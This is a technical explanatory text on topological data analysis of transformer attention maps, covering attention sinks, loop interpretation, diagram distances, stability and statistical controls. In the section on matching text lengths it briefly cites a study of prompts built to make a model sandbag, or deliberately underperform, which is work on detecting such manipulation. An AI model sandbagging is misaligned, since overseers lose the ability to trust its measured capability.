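A void needs at least six tokens. For any token on the smallest shell that encloses the void, its neighbours on the shell must form an open loop, which takes at least four tokens. Otherwise, triangles could fill the loop and the shell would not need the first token. The shell must also contain at least one more token that is not linked to the first, because a token linked to all the others would fill the void, as explained below.

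The smallest case is the octahedron, which also appeared among the corners of the hexagon. Divide six tokens into three pairs, and let each token give 0.25 of its attention to each of the four tokens outside its pair and nothing to its partner or itself:

$$A = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&1&1&1 \\ 0&0&1&1&1&1 \\ 1&1&0&0&1&1 \\ 1&1&0&0&1&1 \\ 1&1&1&1&0&0 \\ 1&1&1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map is symmetric, so the mean and the maximum give the same distances: 0.75 between tokens of different pairs and 1 between partners. The void appears at 0.75, when the tokens form a hollow octahedron, and fills in at 1, when the partners link up. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, so in a real map the void would die slightly below 1. All five H0 deaths are at 0.75, and there are no loops.

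With the mean, the earliest a void can form is at a distance of 0.75. Every token on a smallest shell has at least four neighbours on it, so a shell of k tokens has at least 2k edges. These edges share a total weight of at most k/2, so the weakest has a weight of at most 0.25 and a distance of at least 0.75. Since distances go no higher than 1, no void can have a persistence above 0.25. To produce a void, a head must spread the attention of several tokens almost evenly over the same small set while leaving particular pairs out. It isn't clear what linguistic function would require that pattern.

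### When one token links to all the others

Suppose some token s is within distance r of every other token. If the Rips complex at threshold r contains a simplex without s, it also contains that simplex with s added, because the simplex's own edges and the edges from s to its corners are all present. A complex with this property is called a cone, and s is its apex.

A cone has no loops or voids. Joining s to each edge of a loop that avoids s gives a ring of filled triangles, like the slices of a pie. Every edge from s to a token on the loop belongs to two triangles, so it cancels in arithmetic modulo 2, and the boundary of the triangles together is the loop itself.

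The same idea works for any cycle z of dimension 1 or higher. Write z as z₀ + s∗y, where z₀ contains the simplices without s, and s∗y stands for the simplices of y with s added to each. Because z has no boundary, the terms without s must cancel, which gives ∂z₀ = y. Then

$$\partial(s * z_0) = z_0 + s * \partial z_0 = z_0 + s * y = z.$$

So z is the boundary of s∗z₀ and is therefore filled in homology. Since s keeps its links as the threshold rises, no loop or void can exist from r onwards. The smallest such r, called the enclosing radius, is the minimum over all tokens of the distance to the farthest other token. *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes a widely used program for computing Rips diagrams that stops at this radius unless the user sets another threshold.

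Suppose every token in a text, including the first, gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token. If the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the larger of the two attention weights between them, the first token is 0.2 from every other token. The other tokens are at least 0.8 apart, because each has only 0.2 of its attention left. No tokens are connected below 0.2, and from 0.2 onwards the complex is a cone, which has no loops or voids. The diagram therefore consists only of n − 1 deaths at 0.2, regardless of the text or how the tokens distribute their remaining attention.

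A weight below 0.8 can be enough. With the maximum, or with the mean in a decoder, there are no loops or voids if each of the other tokens gives the sink at least half of its attention. With the mean in an encoder, two thirds is enough. The separator head of Cherniavskii and colleagues fits this, since its star is present at a weight of 0.5 and its diagram has no loops.

In a head with a strong sink, loops come from the few tokens that don't follow the general pattern, and a single row of the map can be enough to create one. Suppose one token in the 0.8 example instead gives 0.45 to each of two ordinary tokens and almost nothing to the sink. Together with those two tokens and the sink, it forms a loop that appears at 0.55 and lasts until at least 0.8.

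### Attention sinks in current models

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies of sinks, reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. The largest weight can still be less than half of the total. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium, an older model, the first token receives 52 percent of all attention. This is an average, so many heads could be well above half and others well below.

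The strength of the sink varies within a model. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that attention to the first token in Llama-2-7B is low in the initial layers and rises sharply around layer 2. *Surgery* (2026) reports that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the sink is strong in the first head of layer 32 and weak in the first head of layer 1. If loops become rarer after the first layers, the sink alone could explain it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also finds that its measure of sinks tends to fall as texts get longer, so text length could also affect the number of loops by changing the strength of the sink.

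Sinks don't require a causal mask. Su and colleagues recount that in BERT, early heads favour the classification token, middle heads the separator, and deep heads periods and commas. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds sinks in LLaDA-8B, whose attention also runs in both directions.

There can be more than one sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks that arise in the middle layers of some models. In a long text from DeepSeek-14B, they were at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. A second sink can have the opposite effect on the diagram by creating loops. Suppose 40 tokens each give 0.4 of their attention to one sink and 0.4 to another, and the sinks hardly attend to each other. With the maximum, every pair of these tokens forms a ring with the two sinks. This gives 39 independent loops, which form at 0.6 and last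 until at least 0.8, although none of the 40 tokens has a strong link to any other. If the second sink gives 0.4 or more of its attention to the first, the complex is a cone again and all 39 loops disappear.

A common explanation for sinks is that softmax forces each row to sum to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and a token with little content does the least harm. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much. On either account, the star in a sink head reflects how little the head is doing more than it reflects relations between words. H0 is also redundant in such a head, because in a decoder whose first token receives at least half of every row, the mean H0 death computed with the maximum is exactly 1 minus the average weight that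 later tokens give to the first.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that such heads do little. It reports that switching off individual heads with the highest sink scores in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B consistently made very little difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The experiment used one benchmark and switched off one head at a time, so these heads could still matter together or for other tasks. But it does show that a head can have a very distinct topology and hardly affect the answers.

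Removing the sink before computing distances may make loops appear among the remaining tokens. In the 0.8 example, those loops would describe only a fifth of the attention.

Some newer models reduce sinks by design. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, which adds gates to its attention, and GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash, which add a learned bias to absorb surplus attention. If the softmax assigns some of the weight to that bias, the weights on the real tokens add up to less than 1. This change alone could cause a difference in loops between one of these models and an older one.

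### Feedback loops and information bottlenecks

The mathematics supports none of the following interpretations of loops and voids. In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, a study of manipulated prompts, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) write that loops can indicate "cyclical patterns or feedback loops" and voids "constraints or information bottlenecks". Samaga and colleagues, who look for hallucinated answers, suggest that some loops may be "flawed, circular reasoning pathways".

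Feedback requires a path that returns to its starting point. As the previous section noted, the only such paths in a decoder's attention go from a token directly to itself, and the distances don't depend on those weights.

A loop in a decoder's map must therefore have arrows that don't run around it. The latest token in the loop attends to both of its neighbours, and both neighbours of the earliest token attend to it. Take this map:

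$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the maximum, the four tokens form a loop from 0.6 to 0.9. Token 4 attends to tokens 2 and 3, and both attend to token 1, so the loop consists of two parallel routes from 4 to 1. There is little direct attention from 4 to 1 or from 3 to 2.

The same holds across layers. Information in a decoder can pass to later tokens as it moves through the layers, but it can't return to earlier ones. A loop that persists from layer to layer, as in the method of Samaga and colleagues, is therefore not a feedback circuit either. When a model writes text, each new token becomes part of its input, but this happens between generation steps, not inside an attention map.

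A BERT head can contain a directed ring, but a loop that appears after symmetrisation isn't evidence of one. Even a directed ring would not create feedback within the head. The head uses its map once, to average value vectors it has already computed, so information moves only one step. Over several layers of an encoder, information can return to the token it came from, but two tokens that attend to each other are enough for that, and they form no loop in the Rips complex.

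Interpreting a loop as "circular reasoning" requires an even larger inference. Circular reasoning is an argument whose conclusion is among its premises, and four tokens with strong links between neighbours are not an argument. Samaga and colleagues propose this interpretation as a hypothesis, and a classifier that uses their loops could work well even if the interpretation is wrong.

The tokens around a void are well connected, so a void does not indicate a bottleneck. A bottleneck is a point that most routes through a network have to pass through, so removing it breaks the network apart. In the octahedron, each token links to four others, and separating two partners would require removing all four remaining tokens. The clearest bottleneck in an attention map is a sink, and a strong sink rules out voids. An attention map has only a number for each pair of tokens, with no space between them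 that could be empty, so a void in it does not surround a region with no data, as it can for points in a space.

Tsai and colleagues list an "interpretability gap" among the limitations of their work, saying that it is still difficult to connect a particular loop to a concrete linguistic or semantic phenomenon.

### Which tokens form a loop

To make that connection, we first need to know which tokens are in the loop. The diagram gives only the thresholds at which the loop appears and disappears, but the usual algorithm can also produce a representative cycle, a list of edges that run around the loop.

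The algorithm works on a boundary matrix. For loops, each row stands for an edge and each column for a triangle, both in order of appearance, and a 1 marks each edge of a triangle. The program goes through the columns from left to right. If a column's lowest 1 is in the same row as that of an earlier column, the program adds the earlier column modulo 2, and repeats this until no earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row or the column is empty. The lowest 1 in each column that isn't empty then pairs the edge that closes a loop with the triangle that fills it.

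Bauer uses a rectangle with sides 3 and 4 and diagonals 5 as an example. Call its corners a, b, c and d in order. Three of its four triangles are enough to find the loop:

| Edge (length) | bcd | acd | abc | abc after adding acd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cd (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ab (3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bc (4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| da (4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ac (5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bd (5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

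In the column for triangle bcd, the lowest 1 is in the row for edge bd. The triangle and the edge both appear at 5, so the pair has no persistence and is left out of the diagram. The same is true of acd and ac. The lowest 1 in the column for abc is also in the row for ac, so the program adds the column for acd to it. The lowest 1 is then in the row for da, which has length 4. The loop therefore forms at 4 and dies at 5, and the finished column lists its four sides. The same steps applied to attention distances would identify four tokens.

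That list isn't unique. Suppose a fifth point e is close to both a and b but far from c and d, so that the triangle abe is already filled. The rings a–b–c–d and a–e–b–c–d then differ only by the boundary of a filled triangle, so they count as the same loop in homology. Which one the program returns depends on the order of the columns. If two loops are open at once, it may also return their sum in place of the second. Whether a loop "contains" a certain word may therefore depend on which representative is returned.

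If all the distances differ, the edge that closes the loop and the edge whose addition fills it are the same whichever ring the program returns, so these two edges are more reliable than the ring itself. Researchers can name the tokens on those edges without choosing a representative ring, or they can find the shortest ring and state that they chose it by length. Either method shows where the loop is, but not whether the model uses it.

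### Algorithms and cost

The cost of H0 grows roughly with the square of the text length. H1 requires triangles and H2 tetrahedra, whose numbers grow much faster:

| Tokens | Edges | Triangles | Tetrahedra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 496 | 4,960 | 35,960 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 341,376 | 10,668,000 |
| 512 | 130,816 | 22,238,720 | 2,829,877,120 |

Listing every tetrahedron for a single head on a 512-token text would take about 23 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. The smaller BERT has 144 heads, so researchers rarely compute H2 on long texts.

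Ripser avoids much of this work. It recomputes each column of the matrix when needed instead of storing them all. It also uses cohomology, which amounts to reducing the transposed matrix and gives the same diagram. Finding voids then takes columns for triangles instead of the far more numerous tetrahedra. Ripser also uses clearing, which skips columns that earlier results show will end up empty. For 192 points and all dimensions up to H2, Bauer calculates that cohomology and clearing together reduce the number of columns from 56,050,096 to 1,161,472. By the same formulas, a map of 512 tokens would go from 2.85 billion columns to 22.2 million, or from 22.4 million to 130,817 without H2.

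Many of the remaining columns need no reduction. Bauer proves that if all distances differ, the program can read off every zero-persistence pair in H1 directly, so only loops that appear in the diagram can require further work. Transposing the matrix saves time but makes loops harder to interpret, because the new columns don't list the edges around a loop and finding representative cycles takes an extra computation.

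Cherniavskii and colleagues report computation times for all 144 BERT heads on a 512-token text, using a version of Ripser for graphics cards. Computing the average H0 death took 2.41 seconds on a Tesla K80. Comparing two attention graphs, which requires H1 on a graph with twice as many points, took 94.5 seconds.

The amount of computation also depends on the head. If every token gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink, the enclosing radius is 0.2 when the map is symmetrized with the maximum. At that threshold there are only n − 1 edges and no triangles, so a program that stops there has almost nothing to compute. Maps without a strong sink, where loops and voids can form, take the most computation.

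## Comparing diagrams and ruling out length, chance and simpler explanations

Most studies of attention topology compare two groups of texts, such as true and hallucinated answers, and report that their diagrams differ. Supporting this claim requires a measure of the distance between diagrams, and checks that the difference doesn't come from text length, chance, or a property of attention that is easier to measure than its topology.

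### From diagrams to numbers

Two diagrams rarely have the same number of points, but most classifiers need the same number of inputs for every text. Researchers therefore turn each diagram into a list of numbers of fixed length, and the common methods all lose some of the diagram's information.

A Betti curve counts the features present at each threshold, and researchers sample it on a grid. With samples at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a loop from 0.6 to 0.9 becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The curve doesn't record which birth belongs to which death. One loop from 0.5 to 0.9 has the same curve as two loops, one from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other from 0.7 to 0.9, so long-lived and short-lived features can look alike.

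*Instability of the Betti Sequence for Persistent Homology* (Johnson and Jung, 2021) describes further problems with the grid. A loop that lasts from 0.55 to 0.7 falls between two samples and adds nothing to the list. A loop that forms at 0.499 counts at threshold 0.5 but one that forms at 0.501 doesn't, so a tiny change in attention can change an entry by 1. Johnson and Jung prove that no fixed multiple of the change in the diagram bounds the change in the counts. They propose a smoothed version without this problem and note that a finer grid may make the effect insignificant in practice.

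Adams, Chepushtanova and colleagues (2015), in *Persistence Images*, turn a diagram into a small picture. They replace each point's death with its persistence, so the loop at (0.6, 0.9) moves to (0.6, 0.3). They then put a bell-shaped hill on each point and multiply its height by a weight that falls to 0 as the persistence does, so features with very low persistence add almost nothing. Finally, they lay a grid over the plane and compute the volume of the hills above each square.

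Points closer together than the width of the hills merge in the picture. The picture also depends on the grid and the weight. Researchers usually give more weight to longer-lived features, but this can underweight useful ones. Adams and colleagues cite a study of brain arteries in which features of medium persistence best predicted a person's age.

Persistence entropy reduces the diagram to one number. If the features have persistences ℓ₁ to ℓₘ with total L, it is

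$$E = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\ell_i}{L}\log\frac{\ell_i}{L}.$$

Persistent entropy equals log m when all m persistences are equal, and it is lower when a few of them dominate. *On the stability of persistent entropy and new summary functions for TDA* (2018) gives a general result on how little it changes when the data change slightly. Entropy ignores birth values and the overall scale of the persistences, so three loops that each last 0.3 have the same entropy as three that each last 0.003 (log 3, or about 1.10), and a single loop has entropy 0 however long it lasts.

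The choice among these summaries affects the results. Samaga and colleagues tried all three on Llama-2-7B to detect hallucinated passages. Persistence images scored 82, entropy 76 and Betti curves 75, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A researcher who tries several summaries and reports only the best is therefore likely to overstate the result.

### Bottleneck and Wasserstein distances

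One can also compare two diagrams X and Y directly, by matching every point with a point in the other diagram or with the diagonal. The distance between two matched points is the difference between their births or between their deaths, whichever is larger. The distance from a point to the diagonal is half its persistence, because raising its birth and lowering its death by that amount makes the feature vanish.

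The bottleneck distance is the largest single cost under the matching φ that makes this cost as small as possible. The p-Wasserstein distance adds up all the costs instead:

$$d_B(X,Y)=\min_{\varphi}\,\max_{x}\,\lVert x-\varphi(x)\rVert_\infty, \qquad W_p(X,Y)=\min_{\varphi}\Big(\sum_{x}\lVert x-\varphi(x)\rVert_\infty^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Suppose one diagram has a single loop at (0.6, 0.9) and the other has a single loop at (0.4, 0.9). Matching the loops with each other gives a distance of 0.2, because the births differ by 0.2 and the deaths are equal. Matching each loop with the diagonal instead gives distances of 0.15 and 0.25. The bottleneck distance is the smaller of the two matchings' largest distances, 0.2 and 0.25, so it is 0.2. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smaller of their sums, 0.2 and 0.4, so it is also 0.2.

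With more points, the two distances can differ a lot. If 20 long-lived loops each shift by 0.01, the bottleneck distance is 0.01 and the 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.2. The bottleneck distance is more useful for detecting a large change in one feature, and the Wasserstein distance for detecting small changes in many.

Definitions of the Wasserstein distance also vary. Robinson and Turner (2013), in *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis*, use straight-line distances for p = 2, so the loop at (0.6, 0.9) is 0.21 from the diagonal instead of 0.15. Wasserstein distances from two studies are comparable only if both use the same definition.

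### What stability guarantees

The stability theorem limits how much a diagram can change when the distances between tokens change. For two distance tables D and D′ on the same tokens, and for homology in any dimension k,

$$d_B\big(\mathrm{Dgm}_k(D),\,\mathrm{Dgm}_k(D')\big)\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\,\lvert D_{ij}-D'_{ij}\rvert.$$

*A Distance Between Filtered Spaces Via Tripods* (Mémoli, 2017) gives the stability theorem for any two filtrations on the same finite set. The theorem doesn't require the triangle inequality, so it applies to attention distances. It works for the Rips complex because every simplex appears together with its longest edge, so if no distance changes by more than 0.01, no simplex appears more than 0.01 earlier or later.

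The bottleneck distance can equal the limit, as it does for the two four-token rings from the section on distances. When the larger of the two weights between a pair of tokens sets their distance, neighbours are 0.4 apart in the ring with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.6 apart in the balanced ring. Opposite tokens are 0.9 apart in both, so the largest change in any distance is 0.2. The loops are at (0.4, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.9) in the diagrams, so the bottleneck distance is also 0.2.

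If the distance is 1 minus the maximum or the mean of the two weights, it never changes by more than the weights do. Rounding errors of 0.001 in an attention map can therefore move the points of its diagram by at most 0.001. Persistence images have a weaker guarantee. Adams and colleagues prove that an image changes little when the 1-Wasserstein distance between two diagrams is small, but this distance can be large if hundreds of points each move slightly.

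Min-max rescaling removes the guarantee. Before rescaling, the loop of the almost uniform ring lasts only from 0.74 to 0.76. Afterwards it has the longest persistence possible, yet changing each original weight by slightly more than 0.01 can still destroy it. Tsai and colleagues rescale the weights of their maps this way.

The theorem is also of little use when texts differ in length. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) handles point sets of different sizes by giving every point at least one partner in the other set. The bottleneck distance is then at most the largest difference between corresponding distances under the best pairing. Mémoli's version covers tables that violate the triangle inequality. But when one text is longer, at least two of its tokens must share a partner, so the distance between them corresponds to a distance of 0 in the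 shorter text. That distance is often close to 1, which makes the bound close to 1 as well, but the bottleneck distance between finite points with births and deaths between 0 and 1 can never exceed 0.5.

Stability covers the points in the diagram but not the tokens behind them. Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner (2015) explain in *Stabilizing the unstable output of persistent homology computations* that the simplex that creates a feature can change when the data change slightly. Suppose the two longest sides of a ring have lengths 0.599 and 0.600. The longer side closes the loop, but a change of 0.002 can make the other side close it instead. The loop hardly moves in the diagram, but a researcher who names the tokens on the closing edge would name different ones. Bendich and colleagues suggest perturbing the input many times and averaging the output, which could show how often each edge closes the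 loop.

By the theorem, similar maps have similar diagrams, but very different maps can also share a diagram, as the chain and the star in the previous section do. The theorem is also only about tables of numbers, so a stable difference can lie in a head that hardly affects the model's output. Only an experiment on that head can show how much it affects the output.

### Match the lengths

If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, every weight is 1/n and every distance is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.90 for 10 tokens and 0.975 for 40. The head does the same thing in both texts, but its H0 diagrams are far apart. The short text has 9 finite deaths and the long one has 39. Nine of the long text's points can match the short text's, each 0.075 away, but the other 30 have to match with the diagonal, each 0.4875 away. So the bottleneck distance is 0.49, close to the highest possible value, and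 the 1-Wasserstein distance is 15.3.

Text length still affects the distances, whatever the head attends to. Each of the n rows in an attention map sums to 1, so the average weight over the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tokens can't exceed 1/(n − 1). If the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the mean of the two attention weights between them, the average distance is at least 0.889 for 10 tokens and 0.974 for 40.

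A classifier can also pick up the length without anyone giving it the token count. AlMarri summarises the H0 deaths of each head by ten numbers, which include their mean d̄ and their sum S. Since there are n − 1 finite deaths, S = (n − 1)d̄, and therefore

$$n = 1 + \frac{S}{\bar d}.$$

For uniform attention over 40 tokens, this gives 1 + 38.025/0.975 = 40. A linear classifier can't divide one input by another, so this identity doesn't prove that AlMarri's classifier used length. But some of the ten numbers depend strongly on length by themselves. When attention is uniform, going from 10 to 40 tokens raises the sum from 8.1 to 38.0 and the entropy of the deaths from 2.20 to 3.66.

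AlMarri checked for a length effect by training the same type of classifier on length alone. It gave every sentence the more common label, "acceptable". A simple length effect is therefore unlikely for those sentences, although AlMarri notes that the topological features may still contain information about length.

A single formula can't correct for length in every head. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens, n, would make uniform heads comparable across texts. But if a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink and the map is symmetrized with the maximum, all its H0 deaths are at 0.2, whether the text has 10 tokens or 40. Multiplying by n would make these two texts look different.

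Matching the texts by length is safer. For each text in one group, researchers can choose one from the other group with the same number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer. They can also cut all texts to the same length if none is shorter than that, though this can remove the part that matters.

Matching isn't possible when the manipulation itself adds text. Tsai and colleagues study prompts designed to make a model sandbag, or perform worse than it can. Their example adds a warning about compliance reviews before an otherwise unchanged text, so the manipulated version is longer. The control should have a neutral passage of the same number of tokens in the same position. Their safe coding prompt is closer to such a control, because it begins with "Write secure code for:" where the manipulated prompt begins with a malicious instruction. A neutral passage also has its own topology,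 so it is better to try several.

### Shuffle the labels

Even if two groups of texts come from the same source, their diagrams will differ somewhat by chance. Robinson and Turner use a permutation test to find out whether the observed difference is larger than chance would explain. They compute the distance between every two diagrams and then measure how spread out each group is:

$$T = \frac{Q_1}{n_1(n_1-1)} + \frac{Q_2}{n_2(n_2-1)}$$

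Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of diagrams in the two groups. Q₁ is the sum of squared distances over all pairs of diagrams in the first group, with each pair counted once, and Q₂ is the same sum for the second group. If the groups differ, diagrams within a group are closer together than diagrams from different groups, and T is small. The next step is to reassign the group labels at random N times and compute T each time. If Z of these random assignments give a T at least as small as the real one, the p-value is (Z + 1)/(N + 1).

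A p-value computed in this way is never 0, and with 999 shuffles it can't fall below 0.001. Very small groups can't give a low p-value. Six diagrams can be divided into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, and swapping the two labels doesn't change T, so the p-value is at least 2/20, or 0.1.

The test needs distances between many pairs of diagrams, which *Beyond the Lower-Star Filtration* (2026) describes as computationally demanding for large data sets. For 100 texts, there are 4,950 pairs per head, or 712,800 across the 144 heads of the smaller BERT. Each distance needs to be computed only once, because a shuffle changes only which distances are summed.

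The choice of distance affects how often the test finds a real difference. In a simulation, Robinson and Turner drew samples of 50 noisy points from either a circle of radius 1 or a pair of circles with radii 0.9 and 1.1. They compared ten diagrams of each kind and repeated this 100 times for every noise level. Tests based on the bottleneck distance did much worse than those based on Wasserstein distances, possibly because the bottleneck distance depends on a single pair of points and ignores smaller differences elsewhere. The bottleneck distance is therefore a poor choice as the only distance in a test on attention maps.

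The test assumes that the diagrams are independent. If each manipulated prompt is a normal prompt with a few words added, the two prompts' diagrams are related, and the shuffle should swap labels only within each pair. Diagrams of sentences from the same document are also related, so if a whole document belongs to one group, its sentences should share a label in every shuffle.

A low p-value is evidence that two groups differ, but it doesn't show why. Robinson and Turner also applied their test to brain scans of 25 adults with ADHD and 41 people without it. They computed 30 p-values for different subgroups and dimensions, and three were 0.01 or less. But about a quarter of the people without ADHD were under 20, compared with none of those with ADHD, and Robinson and Turner point out that they did not control for age. Text length can cause the same problem in a study of attention maps, and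 more shuffles wouldn't help.

### Shuffle the weights

Random numbers produce loops too, so shuffling labels can't show whether the loops in a single map reflect any organisation. *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, by Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), addresses this question for neurons. They recorded 88 cells in the hippocampus of a rat exploring an open area, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in a particular place. They computed the correlation between every two cells, added edges from the strongest correlation to the weakest, and counted loops, voids and three-dimensional holes as they went.

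They compared the resulting Betti curves with those of two kinds of artificial table. They made random tables by shuffling the correlations among the pairs of cells, and geometric tables by placing random points in a cube of between 5 and 88 dimensions and giving closer pairs of points higher values. The random tables had far more holes than the geometric ones. In a geometric table, if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a and c tend to be close too, so triangles form early and fill the holes.

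The curves for the rat's cells were about ten times lower than the average for 1,000 shuffled tables and within the range of the geometric ones. In this case, the structured data had fewer holes than the shuffled data. A large number of loops in an attention map is therefore not by itself a sign of organisation, and only a comparison with random maps can show whether the number is high or low.

Giusti and colleagues plot their curves against the share of edges present instead of the threshold. Applying any increasing function to the correlations leaves the curve unchanged, because only their order matters. Plotting attention maps this way would remove the shift from 0.90 to 0.975 in longer texts, along with all information about how strong the attention is. It would not remove the whole length effect, because random tables with more points also have more loops.

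Shuffling all the weights in an attention map also destroys any attention sink, and a strong sink is enough to remove all loops. Nearly every head with a sink would then appear to have significantly fewer loops than chance, but this would only reflect the sink. Giusti and colleagues tested a similar explanation, that some cells might simply correlate more strongly with all the others. They generated random tables that kept each cell's expected total correlation, and these had about as many holes as the fully random ones, so differences in total correlation couldn't explain their result. The same check on attention maps could easily show that the sink does explain the lack of loops.

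Researchers can choose how much of an attention map to preserve:

| Shuffle | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Distances among all pairs of tokens | The set of distances | Sinks and all other patterns |
| Weights within each row | Each row's entropy and largest weight | Sinks and all other patterns |
| Weights within each row, except those on the sink and on the token itself | The same, and the sink | Patterns among the other tokens |

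In a decoder, the shuffle within a row should move weights only among earlier tokens, because the mask rules out any other map. Even the last shuffle in the table destroys the chain in a head that attends to the previous token, so a difference between the real map and the shuffled ones may be due to this simple positional pattern.

A further test by Giusti and colleagues shows that a table can differ from random ones without being geometric. They scrambled each simulated cell's map of the places it responded to, then had the cells respond to the rat's real path. These cells had no geometric organisation, yet their tables still had significantly fewer holes than random ones, presumably because all the cells were responding to the same path. Their loops (H1) were within the range for geometric tables, and only the voids and higher-dimensional holes fell outside it. A comparison with one random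 model and in H1 alone would have missed the lack of geometric organisation.

### Count the tests

Testing each of BERT's 144 heads in H0, H1 and H2 takes 432 tests. At the 5 percent level, an average of about 22 will be significant by chance if the two groups of texts don't differ. Finding 20 significant results would therefore be no evidence of a difference. The count can also vary widely because heads that behave alike tend to give false positives together, so one study may find five and another 60.

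The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each head and dimension then needs a p-value below about 0.000116, which takes at least 8,639 shuffles to reach. A less strict method uses the same shuffled labels for all heads and records the most extreme result across them in each shuffle. A head counts as significant only if its real result is more extreme than 95 percent of these recorded results. This method accounts for similarities between heads, but the results first have to be put on a common scale.

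The correction for multiple tests should cover everything the researcher tried, such as different layers, ways of symmetrising and summaries of the diagram. Tsai and colleagues examined correlations between 816 pairs of linguistic and topological features, and found 14 pairs whose p-value changed by more than 0.1 between normal and sandbagging prompts. But p-values vary a lot from sample to sample, so a change in p-value doesn't show that the correlation itself changed. Testing that would require comparing the two correlations directly for each pair and correcting for 816 tests.

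### Fit simpler features

A difference can be real and still have little to do with topology. If a head attends more strongly to a sink in one group of texts, its H0 deaths will be lower, but the average weight on the sink would show this just as well. Researchers can check for this by training the same type of classifier on simpler features of the same maps.

AlMarri uses four statistics per head: the mean entropy of the rows, the mean largest weight in a row, the mean weight a token gives itself, and the mean difference between the two weights linking a pair of tokens. That makes 576 numbers for 144 heads, compared with 1,440 for H0. Both sets of features should come from the same texts and go through the same preparation and training. AlMarri cautions that identical settings don't make the comparison completely fair, because the best setting can depend on the number of features. Tuning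 each classifier separately on the training texts would address this if both get the same number of attempts.

Spectral features, which are based on eigenvalues, are a harder test because they also depend on how the weights are arranged. Samaga and colleagues mention earlier hallucination detectors that use the eigenvalues of the attention map or its Laplacian. The Laplacian overlaps with H0 because its number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components in the graph. In a decoder, the eigenvalues of the attention map are a weak choice because the mask makes them just the diagonal entries, which are the weights of tokens on themselves. The Laplacian of the symmetrised map is a better comparison.

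Another test is to train a classifier on the simple and topological features together. If topology adds something, the combination should do better than the simple features alone, even if topology does worse on its own. Adams and colleagues describe a study of this kind on scans of rock surfaces, some with ancient engravings. The researchers added persistence images to 11 sets of ordinary features. For comparison, they replaced the images with a plain summary of the diagram, which included the number of points and the mean and spread of their persistences. The images improved the results more, which suggests that the positions of the points carried useful information. A similar comparison for attention maps could show whether the diagram contains more than the number of features and their average persistence.

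### Test on new texts and sources

Some researchers choose the heads with the clearest difference and train a classifier on them. If they choose and test on the same texts, they will overestimate the classifier's accuracy. Suppose 144 heads are all useless, each separating two equally large groups of texts with 50 percent accuracy on average. On 100 texts, the accuracies will vary by about 5 percentage points, and the best head will reach around 63 percent by luck if the heads are independent. On new texts, its accuracy will fall back to about 50 percent. Researchers should therefore choose the heads and settings on one set of texts and test them on another.

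The training and test sets must not overlap. AlMarri found and removed test sentences that also occurred in the training data, 6 of 527 from the same sources as the training data and 12 of 516 from other sources.

The result also needs a margin of error, which is commonly estimated with the bootstrap. This method resamples the test set's sentences with replacement, keeping the same number of sentences, and recomputes the score. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores give an interval. But this treats every sentence as independent, and sentences from the same publication often share a topic, an author and a type of construction. The alternative is to resample whole publications, keeping all the sentences from each.

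AlMarri compared the two methods for BERT's own predictions on CoLA, scored by Matthews correlation:

| Test sentences | Score | Interval when drawing sentences | Interval when drawing sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training data | 0.599 | 0.525 to 0.674 | 0.491 to 0.680 |
| From other sources | 0.545 | 0.464 to 0.623 | 0.290 to 0.673 |

The interval for the new sources more than doubles in width. The 497 sentences that remained after filtering come from only six sources, one of which contributes 210, and BERT's score ranges from 0.104 to 0.711 between sources. Six sources are too few for a precise interval, and AlMarri treats the result as exploratory. A difference of a few hundredths between two classifiers could easily depend on which sources are in the test set. Neither interval includes the variation from retraining the model, which would take several training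 runs to measure.

When two classifiers are tested on the same sentences, the interval should be for the difference between their scores, with both scores computed from the same draws. The two classifiers' separate intervals can overlap even when one consistently scores higher.

### Checklist

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Text length | The difference shrinks when the texts have equal token counts, or token count alone predicts the label about as well |
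| Rescaling | The difference disappears when the distances are not rescaled |
| Grid or image settings | The result changes when the grid shifts slightly or the hills become wider |
| Attention sinks | Shuffled maps that keep the sink have as many loops as the real ones |
| Related texts | The p-value rises when labels move only within pairs or by whole documents |
| Too many tests | About 5 percent of the tests are significant, and a second set of texts gives different heads |
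| Choosing heads on the test data | The score falls towards chance on new texts |
| Simpler explanation | Adding topology to simple attention statistics doesn't improve the score |
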